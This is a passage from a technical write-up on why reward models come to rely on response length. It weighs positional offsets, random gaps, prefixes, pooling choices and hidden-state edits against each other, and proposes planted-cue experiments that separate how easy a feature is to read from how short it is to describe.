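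The best control is a model trained with shared offsets. Both models then see the same positions equally often, so unfamiliar positions should harm them about equally. They differ in whether the final index can be used to tell which response is longer. When testing either model, the experimenter should score each response at several offsets and average the results, because a single randomly drawn offset adds noise to the measured lead.

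### The same offset as a placebo in rotary models

In a rotary model, a constant offset should have no effect at all. Such a model computes an attention score from a query vector q, which belongs to the token that is attending, and a key vector k, which belongs to the token it attends to. It first rotates each of them by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let R(t) be the rotation for position t. Rotating one vector by R(t) and the other by R(i) has the same effect on their product as a single rotation by the difference, so the score between positions t and i is

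(R(t)q)ᵀ(R(i)k) = qᵀR(i − t)k.

Adding o to both positions gives

qᵀR((i + o) − (t + o))k = qᵀR(i − t)k.

The attention score is unchanged, and the rotation doesn't change the vectors that attention averages, so the first layer's output stays the same. The second layer therefore receives the same input as before. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the reward stays the same.

The offset can therefore serve as a placebo. The experimenter runs the same code with the same random draws, but the availability of length does not change. If reliance on length changes anyway, the cause is a programming error or rounding. The offset must apply to every token, including the start token. Shifting only the response would change its distance from the prompt, and the argument would no longer hold.

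Rounding could defeat the purpose of a placebo run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, by giving it a small effect that depends on sequence length. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, shifted all positions in Llama-2-7B and compared the resulting attention weights. The weights changed with the shift in bfloat16 but not in the 32-bit format Float32. Most of the discrepancy came from the first token, and it grew with sequence length.

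*Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a failure with a related cause. A long-context model kept dropping the last digit of numbers it had to recall, and computing the rotary encoding in Float32 fixed the problem. Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 1,024 and 2,048 it can represent only every eighth whole number. Computing the rotations in Float32 may not be enough for the placebo, because Wang and colleagues already did this and still lost precision in the products of queries and keys. A safer check is to score a few hundred responses at offsets of 0 and 2,000 with the whole network in Float32. The scores should agree except for tiny rounding differences.

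### Random gaps

Changing position information in a rotary model affects attention only if it changes the distances between tokens. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) changed these distances in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* to help models handle sequences longer than those seen in training. For a sequence of n tokens, they drew n different positions at random from 1 to 2,048, sorted them and assigned them to the tokens in order. A five-token sequence might receive the positions 212, 680, 1,033, 1,590 and 1,871.

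To apply this to preference pairs, the experimenter could draw a new set for each response, with as many positions as it has tokens. If L is the top of the range, then on average

final index = n(L + 1)/(n + 1), gap between neighbours = (L + 1)/(n + 1).

With random gaps, the expected final index is about 2,029 for a response of 100 tokens and 2,044 for one of 400, ignoring the prompt. Without them, the final indices would be 100 and 400. The expected indices differ by only 15 positions, but the final index also varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 20 for the short response and 5 for the long one. The longer response therefore still has the higher final index in about 80% of pairs, more often than with random offsets. A network would need to distinguish positions near 2,048 quite finely to use this difference, and adding a random offset as well would largely hide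 it.

The greater problem is that the spacing between tokens still reveals length. The mean gap is about 20 positions in the short response and 5 in the long one, so an attention head that compares each token's position with its predecessor's can estimate the length. Individual gaps vary about as much as their mean, so 25 of them are enough to estimate the mean to within roughly 20%, which easily separates 20 from 5. Random gaps stop the total distance from revealing length, but the distances between neighbouring tokens then reveal it, which could even make length easier to detect.

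Ruoss and colleagues drew one set of positions per batch. All the sequences in a training step had the same length, so one set fitted them all. A batch of preference pairs contains many lengths, and a programmer might draw one set for the longest response and give each shorter response the first part of it. The result is very different:

| | 100-token response | 400-token response |
|---|---|---|
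| Separate sets: expected final index | 2,029 | 2,044 |
| Separate sets: mean gap | 20 | 5 |
| One truncated set: expected final index | 511 | 2,044 |
| One truncated set: mean gap | 5 | 5 |

When both responses in a pair take their position indices from one truncated set, the spacing no longer indicates length, but the longer response always has the higher final index. Using the published procedure unchanged would therefore hide almost no information about length.

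The evidence that transformers can work with random gaps comes from networks trained from scratch on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. On sequences longer than those in training, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points, and accuracy at familiar lengths was largely unaffected. The method worked with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, as long as the positions stayed in order. A pretrained language model was trained only with neighbouring tokens one position apart, so random gaps will probably harm it much more than random offsets.

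### Padding and prefixes

Another approach is to equalise or randomise the total length of the sequence. Training software already pads the shorter sequences in a batch to the same length, and normally blocks attention to the padding tokens. This masked padding hides very little about length. Padding after the response has no effect on the last real token. The effect of padding before the prompt depends on how the software numbers positions. If it starts counting at the first real token, nothing changes. If it counts the padding too, every sequence ends at the same index, so the last position vector no longer reveals length. However, the first real token's index still reveals it, and the weight 1/t still depends only on the number of visible tokens. In a rotary model, padding before the prompt only shifts all positions by a constant, so it is another placebo.

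Making the padding visible does affect the causal mask. Suppose the experimenter inserts filler tokens between the start token and the prompt until every sequence has 500 tokens. The last token then always gives the start token a weight of 1/500, or 0.002, under uniform attention. But the network can probably tell filler from ordinary text, and the total weight on the filler is

(500 − t)/500,

where t is the number of tokens before the filler went in. This is 0.8 for a sequence of 100 tokens and 0.2 for one of 400. Without the filler, the network had to detect a difference of 0.0075 in the start token's weight. It can now use a difference of 0.6 in the weight on filler, which is 80 times as large, so the manipulation may make length easier to read. Filler made of varied natural sentences would be harder to tell apart from the prompt than one repeated token, but the amount of it would still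 depend on length.

Random neutral prefixes avoid this problem. The experimenter inserts unrelated text, such as an encyclopedia passage, between the start token and the prompt, and draws its length at random for each response. The amount of extra text is then independent of the response. The weight 1/t now also depends on the prefix and is less sensitive to length. With a prefix of 1,000 tokens, the weights for sequences of 100 and 400 tokens become 0.00091 and 0.00071. Unlike offsets, prefixes work in rotary models because they change the number of visible tokens.

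Adding a prefix doesn't change the distance between the last token and the marker that opens the response, so a head that attends to the marker can still use that distance to infer length. Random gaps make the distance a less precise measure of length, so combining them with prefixes is natural in a rotary model. Even with both, length can still be inferred from the spacing of tokens and the content of the response.

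Prefixes also have drawbacks. If their lengths range from 0 to 2,047 tokens, 10,000 pairs need about 20 million extra tokens for every pass over the data. The responses stay the same, but the two in each pair now follow different texts, so anything a reward model adds to a score because of the context no longer cancels within the pair. Shared prefixes are a good control for this, for the same reason that shared offsets are.

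The prefix should come after the start token, since trained models depend on what comes first. Many attention heads put much of their weight on the start token, a pattern called an attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models, the sink moved with it, and replacing the token with a random word suppressed the sink at that position. Their Qwen model has no start token, and some of its heads pass on the identity of the first token. In such a model, every prefix should begin with the same word.

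The table sets out what each change hides. Clues in the content of the response remain in every case.

| Manipulation | Where it hides length | Where length remains | Does the input text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random offsets, model with position vectors | Final index | Final index minus first index; causal mask | No |
| Random offsets, rotary model | Nowhere | Everywhere it was before | No |
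| Random gaps, a separate set per response | Total distance; partly the final index | Spacing between tokens; causal mask | No |
| Masked padding before the prompt, counted in the numbering | Final index, if the model has position vectors | First index; causal mask | No |
| Visible filler to a common total | Final index; weight on the start token | Amount of filler; distance to the response marker | Yes |
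| Random neutral prefixes | Final index; weight on the start token | Distance to the response marker | Yes |

### Checking the manipulation and repairing the damage

All these predictions assume simplified attention patterns, but a trained network may infer length from several sources at once. Experimenters can check most of the manipulations with the code-length and flexible-probe measurements already described.

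| Manipulation | Sign that it worked | Likely damage before adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Random offsets, model with position vectors | Code length is higher with separate offsets than with shared ones | Moderate, if the model rarely saw high positions in training |
| Random offsets, rotary model | Scores at different offsets agree in Float32 | None |
| Random gaps | Code length rises despite the clue in the spacing | Severe |
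| Masked padding before the prompt | Every sequence ends at the same index, and code length rises | Moderate, for the same reason as offsets |
| Visible filler | Code length rises; if it falls, the filler is giving length away | Moderate |
| Random prefixes | Code length is higher with separate prefixes than with shared ones | Small to moderate, as the prefix may distract the model |

The damage estimates in the last column are guesses based on how the models were trained, since none of the work on position encodings described here involved training a reward model. Damage can be tested directly by measuring accuracy on pairs of equal length and different quality. In a constructed example, a reward model with ordinary positions picks the better response in 85% of such pairs, and one trained with random gaps does so in 62%. The average length lead falls from 0.9 to 0.5 points, but the quality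 lead also falls, from 1.3 to 0.7, so the ratio of length lead to quality lead barely changes (0.69 to 0.71). The drop in length lead therefore doesn't support the availability explanation, because the gaps have made the model worse at detecting features in general, not just length.

The remedy is to adapt the language model to the new positions before reward training. The experimenter continues training it to predict the next token of general text, with the usual positions in half the sequences and the altered ones in the other half, until it predicts about equally well under both. Both arms of the experiment, with and without the manipulation, then start reward training from this same adapted network. Adapting only the arm with the manipulation would give it extra training, and any difference in reliance could come from that. The same procedure works for filler and prefixes, with the extra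 text included in half the sequences.

Adaptation can also undo the manipulation. A model that trains on random offsets for long enough may learn to subtract the first index from the last, which would make length as easy to read as before. The experimenter has to measure code length after adaptation, on the network that reward training will start from. If the code length has returned to its original value, the manipulation has failed, and unchanged reliance on length would not be evidence against the availability explanation.

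These checks take little compute compared with the experiment because they need no reward training. The experimenter can try several manipulations and ranges on one adapted model, and keep those that raise the code length of the length feature while leaving that of the quality feature about the same.

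## Changing pooling and editing the hidden state

Information about length can still reach the last token after any change to position information. Experimenters can also intervene on the single vector that the reward head scores. They can change the *pooling*, the rule that turns many hidden states into that vector, or keep the pooling and strengthen, weaken or remove the part of the vector that encodes length.

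### What each pooling rule reveals

Reward models usually score each response from the hidden state of its last token. Yang, Ma and colleagues do this in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), where one model scores several responses at once. The main alternatives are to sum the hidden states of all the response's tokens, average them, or take a weighted average with learned weights.

Whether token vectors are added or averaged, the norm (magnitude) of the result can depend on length even if no single token carries information about length. For example, suppose each token contributes an independent random vector with a mean of zero and an average squared norm of 1. The squared norm of the sum of n such vectors averages n, because the dot products between different vectors average zero. The sum therefore has a norm of about √n, and the mean has a norm of about 1/√n. A linear head cannot use either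 signal, because the weighted sum it computes is positive as often as negative at every length.

Real hidden states usually share a component. Suppose each vector also contains the same fixed vector m, with a norm of 0.1. The sum then contains n copies of m, so a linear head can recover the length directly from the sum. The mean contains one copy of m regardless of length.

| Quantity | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | Can a linear head use it? |
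|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the sum, zero-mean vectors | 10 | 20 | No |
| Norm of the mean, zero-mean vectors | 0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| Sum's component along m | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Mean's component along m | 0.10 | 0.10 | No, it doesn't vary |
| Component along m after rescaling the pooled vector to norm 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 | Yes |

The last row, calculated as 0.1/√(0.01 + 1/n), applies to both the sum and the mean, since they differ only in size. Normalising the pooled vector removes its size but still leaves information about length. In a short response, the random part takes up more of the vector, so less of the normalised vector lies along m. A linear head can read this difference in direction, though it couldn't read the original difference in size. Normalising each token's hidden state before pooling, as most transformers do, doesn't have this effect.

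Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found early evidence that averages reveal length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, they averaged the word vectors of Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words and trained a classifier to sort the averages into eight length bands. It was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, while always choosing the most common band would have been right 20% of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier was not relying on words typical of long sentences. The norm of the average shrank as sentences grew, in line with the 1/√n rule. But the classifier had a hidden layer, so the result doesn't show that a linear head could do the same. The signal is also weaker for chatbot responses, because the norm changes much less between 100 and 400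 tokens than between 5 and 70.

Averaging a transformer's hidden states may hide little about length, because the states already carry position. If the state at position t has a component of c·t along some direction, the last token's component is c·n and the mean's is c·(n + 1)/2. The difference between responses of 100 and 400 tokens is 300c for the last token and 150c for the mean. By the earlier formula for learning speed, halving the signal makes learning four times slower at first, but length remains perfectly readable. The average should also leave out the prompt. With a 50-token prompt, prompt tokens make up a third of the average for a 100-token response and a ninth for a 400-token one, and a head can detect this difference if prompt tokens look different from response tokens.

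Learned attention pooling gives each token a score s and a weight proportional to e^s. If all scores are equal, the result is the plain mean. If one landmark token in a sequence of n tokens scores ln 100 (about 4.6) higher than the others, its weight is 100/(100 + n − 1), which is 0.50 at 100 tokens and 0.20 at 400. Training can therefore make length easier or harder to read from the pooled vector, and the experimenter doesn't control which.

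A fixed read-out token is an extra token that the experimenter appends to every response for the head to score. It stops the identity of the last word from affecting the score, but it can attend to as many tokens as an end-of-text marker can, so it reveals as much about length. The model also has to learn which positions the token should attend to. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) rejected such a token for a small game-playing network because 31,000 examples were too few to teach it to attend to every position.

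### Pooling and style bias in trained reward models

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) used about 40,500 human-labelled pairs to train reward models that differed only in pooling. They tested the models on *RM-Bench* (2024), which varies length and formatting together. The gap between the two accuracies in each row roughly measures reliance on style.

| Base model | Pooling | Accuracy when the correct answer has the richer style | Accuracy when the wrong answer does | Gap in points |
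|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1% | 34.7% | 44.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 79.4% | 29.4% | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 93.6% | 35.0% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 91.5% | 41.4% | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1% | 34.8% | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 86.0% | 43.6% | 42.4 |

Mean pooling reduced the gap in both Qwen models and widened it in Phi. The Qwen result is fragile, though. When Miao and colleagues added extra transformer layers before the pooling in Qwen3-4B, the gap with mean pooling was 57.7 points, about the same as with last-token pooling and no extra layers. Attention pooling gave a gap of 54.3 points. Some of these differences may be variation between training runs.

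The results are hard to interpret because pooling affects the availability of many features at once. On the Phi model, averaging also lowered accuracy in mathematics from 53.1% to 48.7%. If a model relies less on length after its pooling is changed, the cause could be lower availability of length, a different ability to judge quality, or a change in the kinds of function the network tends to learn.

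### Scaling the length direction

A more precise method is to edit the vector just before the head reads it:

h′ = h + (α − 1)(u·h)u,

where u is a direction of norm 1 that records length. The component along u becomes α times as large, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. Setting α to 0 removes the direction, 1 leaves the vector as it was, and larger values amplify it. For any α except 0, dividing the component by α recovers the original vector, so the edit destroys no information. It resembles the change of magnitude that Hermann and colleagues made to their artificial inputs, but leaves the input text alone.

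The edit multiplies the strength of the length signal by α. In the earlier formula, the initial learning speed is proportional to the square of that strength, so α = 4 makes initial learning 16 times faster.

The description of the rule hardly changes. To produce the same scores, the head's weight along u needs only a quarter of its former value. Dividing the weight by 4 saves about log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the code states weights to a fixed number of binary places, but adds 2 bits if the code has to reproduce the scores to a fixed accuracy, because the weight then needs two more binary places. In the constructed training set, using length saves about 0.066 bits per pair, so 2 bits equal the saving from about 30 of the 10,000 pairs. The program that compares lengths from the text doesn't change.

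The table shows the effect on a head that learns only length, which agrees with 65% of the labels. The learning rate is set so that the unedited model reaches a lead of 0.13 after one pass over the data.

| α | Lead of the longer response after 1 pass | After 16 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

After one pass, the lead varies sixtyfold between rules with almost the same description length. All three rows are approaching the ideal 0.619, so amplification alone doesn't push reliance above the ideal in this case, but it can still distort the balance between cues. If quality and length start with equally strong signals, the length lead initially grows half as fast as the quality lead (0.65 − 0.5 against 0.8 − 0.5). With α = 4, it initially grows eight times as fast as the quality lead.

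For a linear head on a frozen network, these figures follow from arithmetic. What remains to be tested is whether ordinary reward training is short enough for the difference in speed to matter. The edit separates learning speed from description length better than a change of architecture does, provided that the experimenter attends to four details:

- **The optimiser.** The factor of 16 assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW, the optimiser in both Miao and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues' work, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This can cancel one factor of α, so the speed-up would lie between 4 and 16.
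- **The place of the edit.** Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score as a weighted sum of the last token's state after a final normalisation, and the edit belongs after that step. If the length direction holds 10% of the squared norm and the edit comes first, normalisation shrinks everything by 37%. The amplification is then 2.5 instead of 4, and the quality signal becomes weaker.
- **The choice of direction.** If u also carries information about quality, the edit amplifies both. The experimenter can estimate u from pairs with the same content and different lengths, and apply the same α to an unrelated direction as a control.
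- **The code for the weights.** The 2-bit figure assumes a code that treats all weights in the relevant range about equally. A code built around small random initial weights charges much more for large ones. Under a normal distribution, a weight ten standard deviations from zero costs 72 bits more than a zero weight, and one at 2.5 standard deviations costs 4.5. The edit therefore doesn't separate learning speed from probability under random parameters.

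### Frozen networks, adapters and full training

Reward training normally adjusts the whole network, so it can undo the edit. With α = 1/4, a stronger length signal lowers the loss while the length lead is below its ideal value, so training pushes the earlier layers to restore the signal. With α = 0, no gradient passes back along u, but the earlier layers can learn to record length in another direction.

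Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, also found that training can change how readable a cue is. They added "!!" to some sentence pairs so that it usually went with one label, and trained a language model to classify the pairs. They then measured how easily a probe could extract the punctuation, using a score that rises as code length falls. The score was 47.6 after ordinary training and 10.2 after training on data in which the punctuation no longer predicted the label.

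The safest design freezes the network and trains only the head. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) propose a similar procedure for removing a protected attribute such as gender. It trains a classifier, removes the attribute from the last hidden state, freezes the network and retrains the last layer. A frozen network can't adapt to the edit, although the head can still use any other direction that records length. However, the result may not carry over to normal reward training, where the network can also learn better features for judging quality.

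Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, look like a compromise. They keep each large weight matrix W frozen and add the product of two thin matrices, which limits how much the network can change. The limit doesn't protect the edit, however. To cancel it before the final normalisation, a matrix that writes to the hidden state only has to become

W + (1/α − 1)u(uᵀW).

The added term has rank one, the smallest change an adapter can make. Miao and colleagues used adapters of rank 96. Cancelling the edit completely would require a rank-one change in every layer that contributes to the length direction, but adapters usually cover many layers.

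It makes sense to run all three versions with the same data and seeds, and to remeasure the strength of the length signal after training. If the edit changes reliance with a frozen network but not with full training, this measurement shows whether the network restored the signal. The experimenter could also re-estimate u every few hundred steps and adjust the edit to hold the signal at its intended strength, although the edit would then keep changing while the network trains.

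### Removing length from finished reward models

The closest published work is by Fein and colleagues, who set α to 0 in reward models that were already trained. Four of their five models were recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a network designed for classifying text.

They used school mathematics problems, because an answer can grow longer and stay correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, to an average of 477 words. The length direction was the difference between two averages,

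u = (mean h of long correct answers − mean h of short correct answers), rescaled to norm 1,

with h taken from the last token of the final layer. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after removing u.

| Reward model | Short correct answer: before | After | Long correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
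| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. Removing one direction reduced that rate to roughly chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to training data curated to discourage verbosity. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of these models, but the improvement in the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant.

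The direction may also capture a wordy style or low information density, because the long answers were rewrites with extra explanation and context. It transferred to other text in the DeBERTa model, where the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

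Fein and colleagues also used the models to choose the best of 64 answers to each of 807 new mathematics problems, with a direction estimated from other problems. The average absolute correlation between score and length within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

They varied the strength of removal only for a different bias, the preference for answers that state high confidence. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the correlation between correctness and the preferred level of confidence was 0.350 before the edit, 0.353 with half the component removed and 0.129 with all of it removed. Complete removal can apparently discard useful information that a partial edit keeps, so it makes sense to test several values of α.

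None of this explains why the model learned to use length as a cue. With a linear head, removing u changes the score by −(u·h)(w·u), which is large if the response has a large component along u and the head gives that direction a large weight. The model would have such a weight whether it came to use length because the rule is short or because length was easy to read. To distinguish these two explanations, the experimenter has to apply the edit before reward training and leave it in place throughout.

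The simple formula also holds only for the final vector. Nadaf ranked the components of two published reward models by their direct contribution to the score, and again by the change in score when activations from another response replaced their own. The average rank correlations between the two rankings were −0.26 and −0.03. An experimenter therefore can't use the direct contributions to predict the effect of editing an earlier layer, because later layers may compensate.

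### What survives removal

Removing one direction may leave length readable from others. Ravfogel and colleagues address this with iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. When they applied 35 rounds to word vectors that encoded gender, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

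Some reward heads have a hidden layer too, including Yang and colleagues', so they might still use length after projection removes its linear traces. They might also use length information in the norm of an averaged vector, which projection is not designed to remove.

Fein and colleagues ran one round of the method on their finished reward models. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random long answer above a random short one, where 0.5 is chance.

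| Reward model | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |

One direction held almost all the linearly readable length information in the AllenAI model, but much less of it in the smallest Skywork model. Amplifying length is therefore easier than suppressing it, because strengthening one direction is enough to make length more available, but weakening one may leave several others that the head can use. These figures come from models that had already undergone reward training, so an experimenter would have to repeat the measurement on the starting language model.

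Further rounds can remove more than the target. Joshi and colleagues applied the method to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Information about how many words the two sentences shared became hard to extract only after about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy on the task had also dropped sharply. Removing information about the added punctuation did little harm. They attribute the difference to shared words being relevant to the correct answer, though not enough to settle it, while the punctuation is irrelevant. In natural preference data, length may behave more like shared words, because a complete answer often needs to be longer.

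*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of projection with a single removal of the difference between two means. It found the single removal preferable and concluded that most of the additional effects of later rounds came from reducing the number of dimensions. An experimenter who needs many rounds to hide length should therefore remove the same number of random directions in a control run. If reliance on length falls just as far in the control, the loss of dimensions is enough to explain the drop.

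## Comparing length with cues that are as simple but harder to read

Hiding length from a network can damage its other abilities, and some of the information tends to remain anyway. An experimenter can avoid both problems by comparing length with a matched cue, without changing the network. The matched cue is as predictive as length and about as short to describe, but harder for the network to read. A reward model should rely on the two cues about equally if description length drives length bias, and much less on the matched cue if availability drives it.

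### Two features with adjustable availability

The best model for such a design is the study of small networks by Hermann and colleagues, who could set predictivity and availability separately. They gave each example a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, from normal distributions centred on y·μ_c and y·μ_s. A larger μ makes the feature's sign match the label more often: 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. They then mixed the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers,

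x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions. The multiplier α, called *amplification*, makes a feature larger in the input without changing its predictivity. They also tried *nesting*, which passes a feature through random network layers before adding it to the input, so that a learner has to undo those layers to recover it.

Amplification separates availability from description length better than nesting does. Amplifying a feature doesn't change the rule "follow the sign of z_s". Nesting puts the feature behind layers with 10,000 random weights each, so a program that recovers it from the input may be much longer. The networks preferred a shallow feature to a deeply nested one, which both explanations predict.

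To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 inputs that covered the combinations of the two features evenly. Let A_s be the share of these inputs on which the network's decision matched the sign of the shortcut feature, and A_c the same share for the core feature. Their score is then equivalent to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|,

which runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. Subtracting an ideal classifier's score gives the *shortcut bias*, their measure of excess reliance. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90% and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight.

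The eight-layer networks, trained on 3,200 examples, could rely more on an amplified feature than on a more predictive one. In one plotted example, the shortcut bias was 0.53. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, deeper networks were more biased. Networks with non-linear activation functions were also more biased than purely linear ones.

A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the same pattern. A linear network shows no bias towards the more available feature, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. The ReLU network would therefore become more sensitive to a feature with 85% predictivity than to one with 90% once the first feature's amplification was about 1.24 times the second's (1.28/1.04). The analysis relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold may not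 hold elsewhere. The linear result agrees with the earlier calculation for a linear reward head on a frozen network, where amplification changed the speed of learning but not the final lead.

Hermann and colleagues then showed an image classifier a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The classifier relied more on the circle's colour as they enlarged the circle. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the classifier relied more on the circle's colour even when the square's colour predicted the label better. On photographs of birds against land or water, classifiers based their answer on the bird more often when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. These changes reduced the background's influence without changing how often it matched the label.

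Moya and colleagues built a similar testbed for preferences. They passed core and spurious features through a fixed non-linear mixer and trained a small reward network on its 20 outputs. An experimenter could amplify the spurious features by multiplying them by a constant before mixing. Features of text can't be multiplied this way, so experiments on reward models that read text need cues that naturally differ in availability.

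### Four planted cues

This hypothetical design uses four cues, one for each combination of short or long description and high or low availability. Each cue gets its own training set of 10,000 pairs and agrees with the label in 65% of them, as length did in the earlier example. Quality again agrees with the label in 80% of pairs. In each set, the experimenter balances the other three cues so that they don't predict the label.

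A reward model scores one response at a time, so the natural description of a cue is a program that scores a response x. For "more words" it is

`len(x.split())`

and for "an even number of words" it is

`1-len(x.split())%2`

which returns 1 for an even count and 0 for an odd one. These take 14 and 18 characters, or 112 and 144 bits. A cue with 65% predictivity saves about 0.066 bits per pair, so the extra 32 bits pay for themselves within 500 pairs.

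Positive sentiment takes far more bits to describe. A program needs a list of positive and negative words. Picking out 1,000 of these from the 10,000 different words in a dataset takes about 4,700 bits, and marking each as positive or negative takes another 1,000. But a pretrained language model has already learned which words are positive. To make a cue that is both long to describe and hard to read, the experimenter can take the 2,000 most common words in the data and put each on a secret list with probability one half. The cue is whether a response contains an even number of words from the list. Describing the list alone takes 2,000 bits.

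Over 10,000 pairs, any of these cues saves about 660 bits, which determines whether an ideal compressor would use it.

| Cue | Bits to describe | Would a compressor use it? | Likely availability after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| More words | 112 | Yes | High |
| Even number of words | 144 | Yes | Low |
| Positive sentiment | About 5,700 | No | High |
| Even number of words from a secret list | Over 2,000 | No | Low |

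For the middle rows, description length, measured from the text, predicts that the reward model will rely on the even word count and not on sentiment, while availability predicts the reverse. To compare the cues directly, the experimenter can also train on pairs in which the response with the even word count is always the one with positive sentiment, then test on pairs in which the two cues conflict.

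Adding one word is enough to plant the right parity. "Rub lemon juice on the stain" has six words, and "Rub some lemon juice on the stain" has seven. Responses that already have the right parity should get an edit too, such as replacing one word with another, so that signs of editing don't predict the label. About half the original responses will have an even count, so the added words should be equally common in even and odd responses. The longer response should have the even count in half the pairs.

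Sentiment needs more care because a few common words could convey most of it. "This works wonderfully" and "This is a tedious job" can introduce the same advice about lemon juice. But if "wonderfully" appears in a thousand pairs, a compressor can save bits by using that word alone, without a full list of sentiment words. Naming one word out of 10,000 and marking it as positive takes about 14 bits, and the compressor recovers those bits once the word separates the two responses in about 210 pairs. The experimenter should therefore keep every sentiment word rarer than that.

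### Earlier contests between cues

Some existing results suggest that a reward model would rely on sentiment more than length. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models a prompt with 16 labelled examples in which two cues predicted the label equally well, then tested them on 1,200 texts where the cues disagreed. For film and restaurant reviews, both models relied far more on sentiment than on length, final punctuation or the presence of a particular word. A bias towards cues that short programs can compute would predict the opposite. But the models learned from a prompt, not by gradient descent, and they may have just recognised a familiar task.

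The preference also depended on earlier training. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 model relied on sentence length in 52.3% of the conflicting cases. A version trained to follow instructions did so in 27.3%. Reward models often start from instruction-trained models, so the experimenter should measure availability on the exact starting model.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences in which a grammatical cue and a surface cue always agreed. Most models followed the grammatical cue rather than sentence length, even without any examples that favoured it, but the models strongly preferred capitalisation. The version with the most pretraining usually ignored whether a sentence contained "the", although that rule is very short, and followed cues such as the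 form of the main verb.

These results also fit poorly with a simple version of the availability explanation. Models with less pretraining could learn most of the grammatical cues when nothing else predicted the label, but they tended to follow surface cues when both kinds were present. Pretraining apparently teaches a network which features to use as well as how to extract them. Decodability alone may therefore not predict which cue a reward model adopts, and code length may predict it only partly.

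### Experiments with noisy parity

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity to control predictivity and availability in a small transformer and in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network. Each feature was a string of d bits, half of which formed a hidden subset. The label depended on whether the number of ones in that subset was odd or even. Paren lowered predictivity by making the feature indicate the wrong label in a fixed share of examples, and lowered availability by increasing d.

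With 8,000 training examples and at most 10,000 training steps, the MLP and the transformer both reliably learned parities of 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the MLP reached 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. When every step used fresh examples, the transformer failed at 12 bits and above. The cause was slow optimisation. On 18-bit parities with 80,000 examples, the transformer's test accuracy was 50% after 10,000 steps but 100% when allowed up to 100,000. Ordinary reward training makes a single pass over its data, so it most resembles the fresh-example condition, where the transformer did worst.

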